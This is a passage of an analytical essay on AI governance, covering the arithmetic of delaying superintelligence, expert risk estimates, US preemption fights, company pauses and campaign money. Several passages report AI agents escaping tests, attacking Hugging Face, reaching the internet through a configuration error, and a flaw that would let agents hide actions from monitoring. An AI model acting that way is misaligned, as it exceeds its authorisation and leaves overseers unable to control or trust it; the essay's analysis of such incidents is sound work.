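Anthropic's experiment "Collective Constitutional AI" showed that members of the public can write usable principles without making a model worse. But Anthropic decided which statements counted and how to word them. It also kept its own constitution, to which it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3 in 2024. The participants had no say over whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or how quickly.

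OpenAI ran a newer version in 2025. The company asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their choices with its published rules for how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI changed some rules and left others alone. This gave participants influence over what ChatGPT says, but OpenAI kept the final decision.

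AI might also make such panels cheaper. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. An AI model drafted statements for divided groups to agree on, then revised them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest advantage. It would also matter who trained the model, for example if a group were using it to decide how to regulate Google.

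No panel in these experiments could stop a company from training its next model. East Fishkill's town board had more power over AI when it put data centres on hold for three years.

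## What delay costs and what it buys

A town's freeze on data centres, Amodei's extra year or two of alignment research and a permanent ban on superintelligence would each slow AI by a different amount. Andreessen objects that slowing AI causes deaths, and supporters of delay answer that rushing it could kill everyone. Both arguments concern deaths, so they are easy to compare roughly.

### The break-even

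About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives, as many on average as a 0.375% chance that everyone dies. If d is the yearly death rate and a the share of deaths that AI would prevent, a year's delay saves more people than it costs when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

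a × d = 0.5 × 0.75% ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Cutting the risk from 10% to 9.6% would be enough to justify a year's delay. To reject the delay, Andreessen therefore has to assume that it would barely reduce the risk. Amodei expects it to reduce the risk by far more than 0.4 percentage points.

The break-even moves when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that a year's delay must buy |
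|---|---|
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Ordinary medical AI would prevent 40% anyway, superintelligence 50% | 0.08 points |
| Benefits spread evenly over 40 years, and later deaths count 3% less each year | 0.22 points |
| Each prevented death adds 12 years of life, while extinction costs everyone 40 | 0.11 points |
| 10^16 future people count as much as the living | 0.0000003 points |

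A slow rollout of cures changes the result less than one might expect. If cures took 40 years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year and still lead to 30 million additional deaths, spread over four decades. The break-even falls only for people who give later deaths less weight, or who expect doctors to find the cures without AI. Which AI the delay covers matters more. A ban that stopped superintelligence but left medical AI alone would lead to far fewer additional deaths than a halt to all AI, if the two could be separated.

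Delay may also add little safety. If the starting risk is p and a year of work removes a fraction g of it, the risk falls by p × g. At a starting risk of 10%, safety researchers would have to remove about 4% of that risk in a year to justify the wait. At 1%, they would have to remove more than a third. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% should reject a year's delay even if it removed the risk completely, at least if only people alive today count.

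### Ten million years for one percentage point

Most of the people extinction would affect may not have been born yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument that seems to favour speed. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. The loss would be far larger if computers could run human minds.

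But galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people can cause lasts years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict. The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that each adds to the total however many others there are, and that lives in the far future count for about as much as lives now.

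A democracy would struggle to act on this reasoning. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. They think governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk a society should accept in return for getting richer. In his simpler model, consumption grows at a rate g for as long as an AI system runs, and every year of running it carries a risk δ of extinction. Society should switch it off when

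v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

If AI raises growth to 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v has climbed from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how much wellbeing people gain from extra income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, already below v's starting value of 6, so society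 should never switch the AI on. Jones made up the risk figures, and his results mainly show how sensitive the answer is to them.

His second model has a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption. With the faster-fading taste for money, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. Even infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because longer lives and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Andreessen's case for taking a serious risk therefore depends on medicine, though his manifesto covers growth and cheap energy at much greater length.

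Jones's second model offers only two choices, AI now or never. When he gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, whereas Bostrom's concern for the future led him to accept enormous delays. The results differ because refusing AI for ever would deprive every later generation of longer lives, while waiting 20 years would not. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses for safety work to the model. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases.

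### Surgery for a fatal illness

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine would hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then lengthens the average life if

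(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also leaves out how the years are distributed among people. A policy certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the same test, though few would call it a success.

Bostrom's main question is when to launch, and here he has a formula. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the chance after a successful one, p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best delay is

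t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a wait of about nine years if the danger falls by 10% a year, and under two years if it falls by 90%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the formula favours an immediate launch, because people would die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes.

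Bostrom's value for m₀ is too high for a delay of a few years. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match 40 remaining years of life, but he also gives the number of deaths as 170,000 a day, which is about 0.75% of the population a year. Both figures can be right because most people now alive will die decades from now. The lower figure is the relevant one for a short delay, and it implies far fewer deaths while waiting. The table shows the best delay if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year.

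| Risk if launched today | Best delay at Bostrom's 2.5% | Best delay at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 10% | none | about 5 years |
| 20% | about 8 months | about 11 years |
| 50% | about 9 years | about 20 years |

The longer delays in the last column are somewhat too long because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Even so, over much of the range that experts consider plausible, the correction turns an argument for launching almost immediately into one for waiting several years.

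Bostrom then finds that the best delay is usually longer for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter for those who expect a much better life after AGI. His most important refinement is to split the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a pause between building it and using it widely. He assumes that researchers would learn fastest just after they had the real system to study. In many cases the best plan is then to develop AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The idea is sensible, but the burst of learning is a guess. Someone who expects a new system to escape during the pause, as Yudkowsky might, would not want it built at all.

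He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse a later, more useful one. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A short pause might also become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer use its lead to take precautions, though he thinks any such lead is only a few months. If rivals carried on, a pause would achieve less.

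In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Häggström treats Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom claims less than Häggström suggests. The forum version of the paper opens with a warning that it leaves out important considerations, including the risk to future generations. One reader on LessWrong predicted that people would still quote it as support for going faster. The reply, apparently Bostrom's, was that the interests of existing people might be one part of a more plausible moral view.

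An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), has more worrying implications. In its model, a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who want to live longer should accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch AGI sooner, so the techniques would not always reduce the danger.

### How large is the risk?

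The largest survey of AI researchers covers more than 2,500 people who had published in leading venues. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and that the averages were higher. In his earlier model, 5% is almost exactly the highest risk worth taking for faster growth without longer lives, but the limit rises to 29% if AI halves the death rate.

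The survey also shows how unreliable such numbers are. Researchers asked about any disaster of this kind caused by AI gave a median of 5%. Others, asked only about disasters caused by people's failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second category is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

Forecasters with good records on other subjects are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament, these "superforecasters" gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among AI specialists. Individual estimates range from LeCun's zero to Yudkowsky's 95% or more. Nearly every position on delay corresponds to a risk estimate between those two.

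Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade, while others are thinking of a century or set no deadline. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control. Some also assume that governments will step in. The answers also depend on who is asked, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying its risks, while those who think it harmless are more likely to build it.

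After the tournament, researchers had worried and unworried forecasters discuss AI risk for several weeks, but neither group changed its views much. The groups disagreed less about the next thousand years than about this century, which suggests that they differ partly over how fast AI will improve and how quickly people will adapt. With no past cases to count, forecasters choose comparisons, and their risk estimates are higher when they think of a more capable species displacing a weaker one than when they think of earlier technologies.

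### What the escaped agents showed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Together with other escapes from tests that year, the attack shows that capable agents will sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers never authorised, that a test environment can fail to contain them, and that developers may not notice at once. Forecasters before 2026 did not have this kind of evidence, and those who were unworried could treat all of this as speculation.

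The incidents do not show that people would lose control of a much stronger system. OpenAI stopped its agents once it knew what they were doing. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without trouble, so the escapes cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. An agent that breaks rules to do well on a test may also be behaving quite differently from one that tries to avoid being switched off, although both would be hard to supervise.

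How much such an event should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if AI were easy to control. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that advanced AI will defy control at 10%. If an escape like this is twice as likely when AI will defy control as when it won't, her estimate should rise to about 18%. If careless testing would produce escapes equally often in both cases, it should stay at 10%. The two sides drew different lessons from the Hugging Face incident largely because they already disagreed about this.

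### What pauses have bought

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 never happened, but OpenAI's earlier delay in releasing GPT-4 gives some evidence of what a pause can achieve. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it the following March. It said that six months of safety work had made GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. That supports Bostrom's idea of pausing late, when the real system is available to study. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and teaching a chatbot to refuse is much easier than controlling a system that can deceive its makers. The companies' pauses of 2026 are too recent to judge this way.

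Biologists have more experience with pausing research. In 1974 leading geneticists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Within two years the United States had safety rules for such work, and researchers had bred a weakened bacterium that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. This pause led to a new review procedure, which covered only a handful of projects.

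The geneticists' pause worked because they knew they needed a microbe that could not survive in the wild. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, AI researchers do not yet have an equivalent goal. A pause might give them time to find one, but nobody can guarantee it.

Spending might provide some of the safety that delay does. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when faced with a death risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per head in a year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending on AI risk averaged 8.1% of national output, without counting future generations. The best level was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk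 was tiny or the money achieved too little. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American output is roughly $300 billion a year, about 500 times what Coefficient Giving has given to work on AI risk in a decade.

### What evidence could settle

Much of the dispute is about quantities that people could measure better. The most useful is how quickly safety work reduces danger. Developers could give outside evaluators a model when training ends and again after three and six months of safety work, and let them use tests the developer has never seen. If serious failures became steadily rarer on those tests, and not only on familiar ones, people would know how much a delay reduces danger. Developers could also publish how many agent tests they run, as well as how many go wrong.

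Researchers can also study what would be lost by delay. If specialised AI produced new cures that passed clinical trials, fewer additional lives would depend on superintelligence. If specialised systems kept failing where more general ones succeeded, the accelerationists' argument would be stronger. If rival countries opened their data centres to inspectors, it would be easier to tell whether a pause in one country would slow the others. None of this evidence could prove that a superintelligence would be safe, but it could rule out some of the more extreme positions on either side.

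People who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about when AGI should arrive. They may disagree about whether preventing future lives harms nobody or is the worst part of extinction. They may also disagree about whether a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones's model treats it as no worse, but some people think that losing the whole species is worse. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, since poor and sick people have less to lose. But poor and sick people might also reasonably object to a gamble that somebody else chose for them.

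How long someone should want to wait also depends on their age. Under Bostrom's formula, if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, a person of roughly 80 (with a 6% chance of dying within the year) should want superintelligence immediately at any risk below about 36%. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting while the risk falls. They can't each choose their own date, because superintelligence would arrive for both at the same time.

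## Who should govern: one dispute seen from every side, and the record of each candidate

Somebody therefore has to choose a single date for everyone. In the United States, the fiercest argument over who should decide such things has been about federal preemption, which would let the federal government stop states from making their own AI rules.

### How Washington tried to override the states

In July 2025, the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting similar language by November, but it failed too.

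On 11 December Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he writes that the country is in a race with its adversaries and that its companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complains about 50 different sets of rules and says a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

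A president cannot repeal a state's law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the task force could still sue over such laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that neither the president nor an agency has the authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

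The pressure still had some effect. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires notices to consumers. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. In Utah, White House officials called an AI safety bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

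In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from adding requirements on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

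Democrats then won Congress, and on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states demand more than federal law does but not less, as with the federal minimum wage. A ceiling would stop them from demanding more. Obernolte has not accepted the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 1 December Butler and Fiefia told a panel in Washington that they did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. Fiefia also objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

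### Seven answers to one question

How much a patchwork of state laws burdens companies depends on how the laws differ. If one state wants a safety plan and another wants the same plan with more detail, a company can write the longer version once. The rules for frontier developers mostly differ in this way, and Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act share the computing threshold of California and New York. Conflicting laws are harder to comply with. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, points to laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need for the check.

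His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. So the case for one national rulebook is reasonable for consumer products and weaker for frontier models.

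The table shows the answer that each position's principles best support. Individual supporters differ.

| Position | Should federal law override the states? | Argument | Deciding value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Yes, with light federal rules | Fifty sets of rules favour companies that can afford lawyers | Freedom to build |
| Technocratic | Only in return for strong federal rules | One expert agency can test a model better than 50 can | Competence |
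| Prohibitionist | Not unless the federal law is a ban | Weak limits are better than none until a ban arrives | Survival |
| National-primacy | Yes | Rules that slow American companies help China | National power |
| Populist | No | Voters can reach a state legislator more easily than they can reach Washington | Popular control |
| AGI-sceptic | No | States deal with discrimination and other harms that frontier bills leave out | Protection from present harms |
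| Pluralist | Only as a floor | States can try different rules, and one regulator's mistake does not affect everyone | Dispersed power |

Accelerationists and supporters of national primacy give the same answer here, but a strict federal law would divide them. Leicht distinguishes four things Republicans may mean by winning the AI race: military supremacy, diplomatic leverage, export earnings and the worldwide use of American models. People who mean export earnings or worldwide use want light rules, while those who mean military supremacy may want the government to take over frontier development, which would be about as burdensome as regulation can get.

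Opponents of preemption are just as mixed. When the June draft came out, a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected to losing state protections.

This fits badly with Oldenburg and Papyshev's analysis, which associates fear of extinction with central control and accelerationism with the rejection of regulation. In the preemption dispute, many people who fear extinction defend state laws, while Leading the Future, the accelerationists' election network, asks for a national framework, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports. Most camps seem to prefer whichever level of government is likelier to do what they want. Someone who expects a catastrophe has good reason to care more about preventing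 it than about federalism, so this preference isn't necessarily hypocritical. But their arguments about states' rights or national unity would probably change with the party in power.

Fiefia is one of the few with a rule for dividing AI regulation between the states and Washington. He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and have Washington handle the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the Catholic principle of subsidiarity.

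Agreement between opponents about a problem can also hide a dispute about the remedy. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes a British parliamentary report that cited both Andreessen's investment firm and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Both warned that large AI companies might capture their regulators. Andreessen wants less regulation, whereas antitrust campaigners want governments to limit the companies' power.

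### Companies: a dropped pledge, short pauses and an accord

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That argument may be right, but it applied equally in 2023. Prohibitionists and populists had predicted that competition would lead companies to abandon voluntary promises. The change was embarrassing for technocrats who had treated such policies as a first draft of regulation.

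Later that year the companies did pause some of their training. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the end of November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, Mynavi News reported.

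These pauses count against the cynical view that no company would ever stop. But those of the summer and September came only after AI agents had escaped or attacked somebody, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Eleven days is long enough to repair a network, and OpenAI did find and fix several flaws, but it is only about 3% of the shortest delay that Amodei thinks alignment research needs. In a separate pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the evaluators had not verified this. Technocrats can fairly cite the pilot review as a reason for outside review of AI companies.

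On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is one page long and has four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

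President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from many of the same companies in 2023. Trump called the new ones "morally binding", but nothing in the Accord enforces them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the problem is familiar. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that soon collapsed.

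Companies that try to govern themselves also risk being sued, both for slowing down and for continuing. In September plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In November four non-profits sued most of the same companies, and Meta, to stop the development of advanced systems that could spread biological weapons and cyberattacks, as announced in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs in both cases have yet to prove their claims. But the antitrust suit was predictable from what accelerationists had said about cartels, and it will make companies more nervous about pausing together.

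### Governments: new powers, little used

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and order them off the market. It can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Four months is too short to judge these powers. Under a similar law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening a case against it.

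The EU meanwhile postponed the same law's rules for AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions from August 2026 to December 2027. Accelerationists can say that Europe has begun to regret its rules, though it kept those for the most powerful models on schedule. AGI-sceptics can say that action on present harms has again been delayed. There is less evidence that attention to superintelligence caused the delay, because the arguments for postponement were mostly about missing technical standards and costs to business.

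American states mainly require transparency. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, a thousandth of the cost of training a $1 billion model. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois requires safety audits. California has also created a process for validating AI auditors, which partly answers Desai's question.

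California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the attack. It was designed to make companies disclose risks rather than contain them, so prohibitionists are right that it offers little protection against loss of control. Accelerationists correctly predicted that states would rush to legislate. Their warning that state rules would drive the industry away has not come true so far, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California. But the law is a weak test of that warning, because it is much less strict than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

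The federal government's record is harder to attribute to any one ideology. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system in which officials examine frontier models before release. Chris Lehane of OpenAI welcomed the order and wanted rules from "democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise" (Fortune, 2026). In July members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

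Accelerationists who expected Trump to keep officials away from AI were therefore wrong. Technocrats got some of the scrutiny they wanted, but no statute setting the standard companies must meet. The task force the attorney general set up to sue states is now part of a larger one, which also pursues criminals and foreign spies who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

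### International bodies: reports without inspectors

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI and a yearly Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. The panel can summarise evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty binds countries that ratify it, but it exempts national security and gives each country some choice over how to apply it to private companies. A network of government institutes compares methods of testing models. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

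None of these bodies can enter a data centre, demand an unreleased model or fine anyone. Believers in national primacy predicted this, since they expect powerful states to keep decisive technologies to themselves. It is awkward for OpenAI's leaders, who proposed an agency with inspectors in 2023, and for anyone whose plan depends on a world authority arriving soon. But governments have declined to try AI inspections, so the record is stronger evidence of a lack of will than of a flaw in the idea.

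### Whom people trust

Surveys suggest that no candidate has a mandate to govern AI alone. The Pew Research Center questioned 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Of the public, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Among the experts, these figures were only slightly lower, at 53% and 55%. Experts at universities trusted companies less than experts at companies did.

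Americans still want regulation. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. People can consistently distrust a government and still want it to act if they also distrust companies and want each to watch the other. In spring 2025, Gallup asked roughly 3,100 adults who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% chose independent experts. This offers technocrats some support, though for experts testing AI rather than governing it.

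AI researchers and the public have disagreed most about whether to trust the military. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. About half trusted university researchers and about half trusted the US military, more than trusted any other group. In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers had high trust in scientific and international organisations and little in national militaries. A national AI project run with the armed forces would therefore have started with more goodwill from the public than from the researchers it needed to hire.

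In the first half of 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries outside the United States whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. The EU had not yet used its powers over frontier models, so people were trusting its reputation. All these surveys came before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and people may have changed their minds since.

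### A fair test for each

A few years without a disaster would be very weak evidence of good governance. Suppose a good governor keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and a bad one lets it reach 2%. The good governor would have about a 95% chance of getting through five years safely and the bad one about 90%, so both would probably look successful. A better test would use frequent events, such as near misses, inspections and delayed releases, with criteria fixed before the results come in.

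- *Companies.* Those that signed the Accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meeting these dates would be a start. A company passes if an auditor finds a serious fault and it holds back a finished model, before anybody is hurt, while a rival keeps selling. If every pause still follows an accident, self-government has failed.
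- *Markets.* They pass if customers and insurers penalise a developer with a poor safety record before a regulator does. They fail if a serious incident costs the developer hardly any business.
- *American states.* Investigators should compare the incidents that developers report to California and New York with those that outsiders discover. If most of the serious ones are missing, the laws don't work. If developers withhold useful products from those states but sell them elsewhere, the accelerationists' objection deserves more weight.
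- *The federal government.* It passes if Congress writes down when officials may block a model, and if they apply the same standard to a company whose chief executive has quarrelled with the president as to one whose chief executive has not.
- *The European Commission.* By the end of 2028 it should have examined at least one frontier model in depth and published what it found. It should also publish how much later new models reach Europeans than Americans, so that people can judge the cost.
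- *International bodies.* Inspectors from outside should visit a large AI data centre in the United States and another in China, and find out what the chips are doing. Failing that, one government should use the incident channel to report a serious accident before journalists discover it.

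## Conviction, interest and votes: what drives the camps and how much support they have

In the fight over federal preemption, most camps backed whichever level of government was more likely to give them what they wanted. A cynic would say that their ideologies also serve their interests. On this view, investors oppose rules because rules cut their returns, the leading laboratories favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and the industry's critics raise alarm because it helps them compete for grants and attention.

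The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known version of this kind of explanation in 1983. In the American South, bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who had the Sunday trade to themselves. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", casting people who fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. His own side also has both believers and people who stand to profit. Verdon believes in a cosmic duty to spread intelligence, and Andreessen's firm owns shares in companies that regulation would burden.

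### Beliefs that cost money

It is hard to tell whether someone sincerely holds a belief that makes him richer, such as Andreessen's opposition to regulation, because a cynic in his position would say the same thing. Positions that burden their holders are better evidence of sincerity. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of California's 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and later endorsed other state laws that bind Anthropic itself.

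A law that starts at 10^26 operations burdens OpenAI and Google about as much as Anthropic and exempts newcomers. This weakens the cynical argument that these laws hurt Anthropic's rivals more. The argument would be stronger if Hot Air's unconfirmed claim about a lower threshold were true.

Gifts from Anthropic's employees are harder to explain by self-interest. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles federal election filings, lists $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike to a committee that supports AI regulation. If a researcher owned, say, 0.01% of the company, a $1 million gift would pay for itself only if it raised Anthropic's value by $10 billion. For most employees, such a gift would be a terrible investment. Andreessen and Brockman probably have more to gain from favorable laws, though $25 million is a lot to spend on such an uncertain return.

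Some OpenAI employees also acted against their apparent interest. They objected so strongly to Brockman's political giving that he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Employees who own shares in OpenAI would gain if light regulation made the company more valuable.

Interest probably explains which beliefs reach a wide audience better than it explains why people hold them. Andreessen can be sincere and still have far more money than DAIR to spread his views. The same is true of Coefficient Giving, whose grants have made people who fear extinction from AI much better organised.

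### Who paid, and how much

The 2026 elections are a test of what this money can do. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

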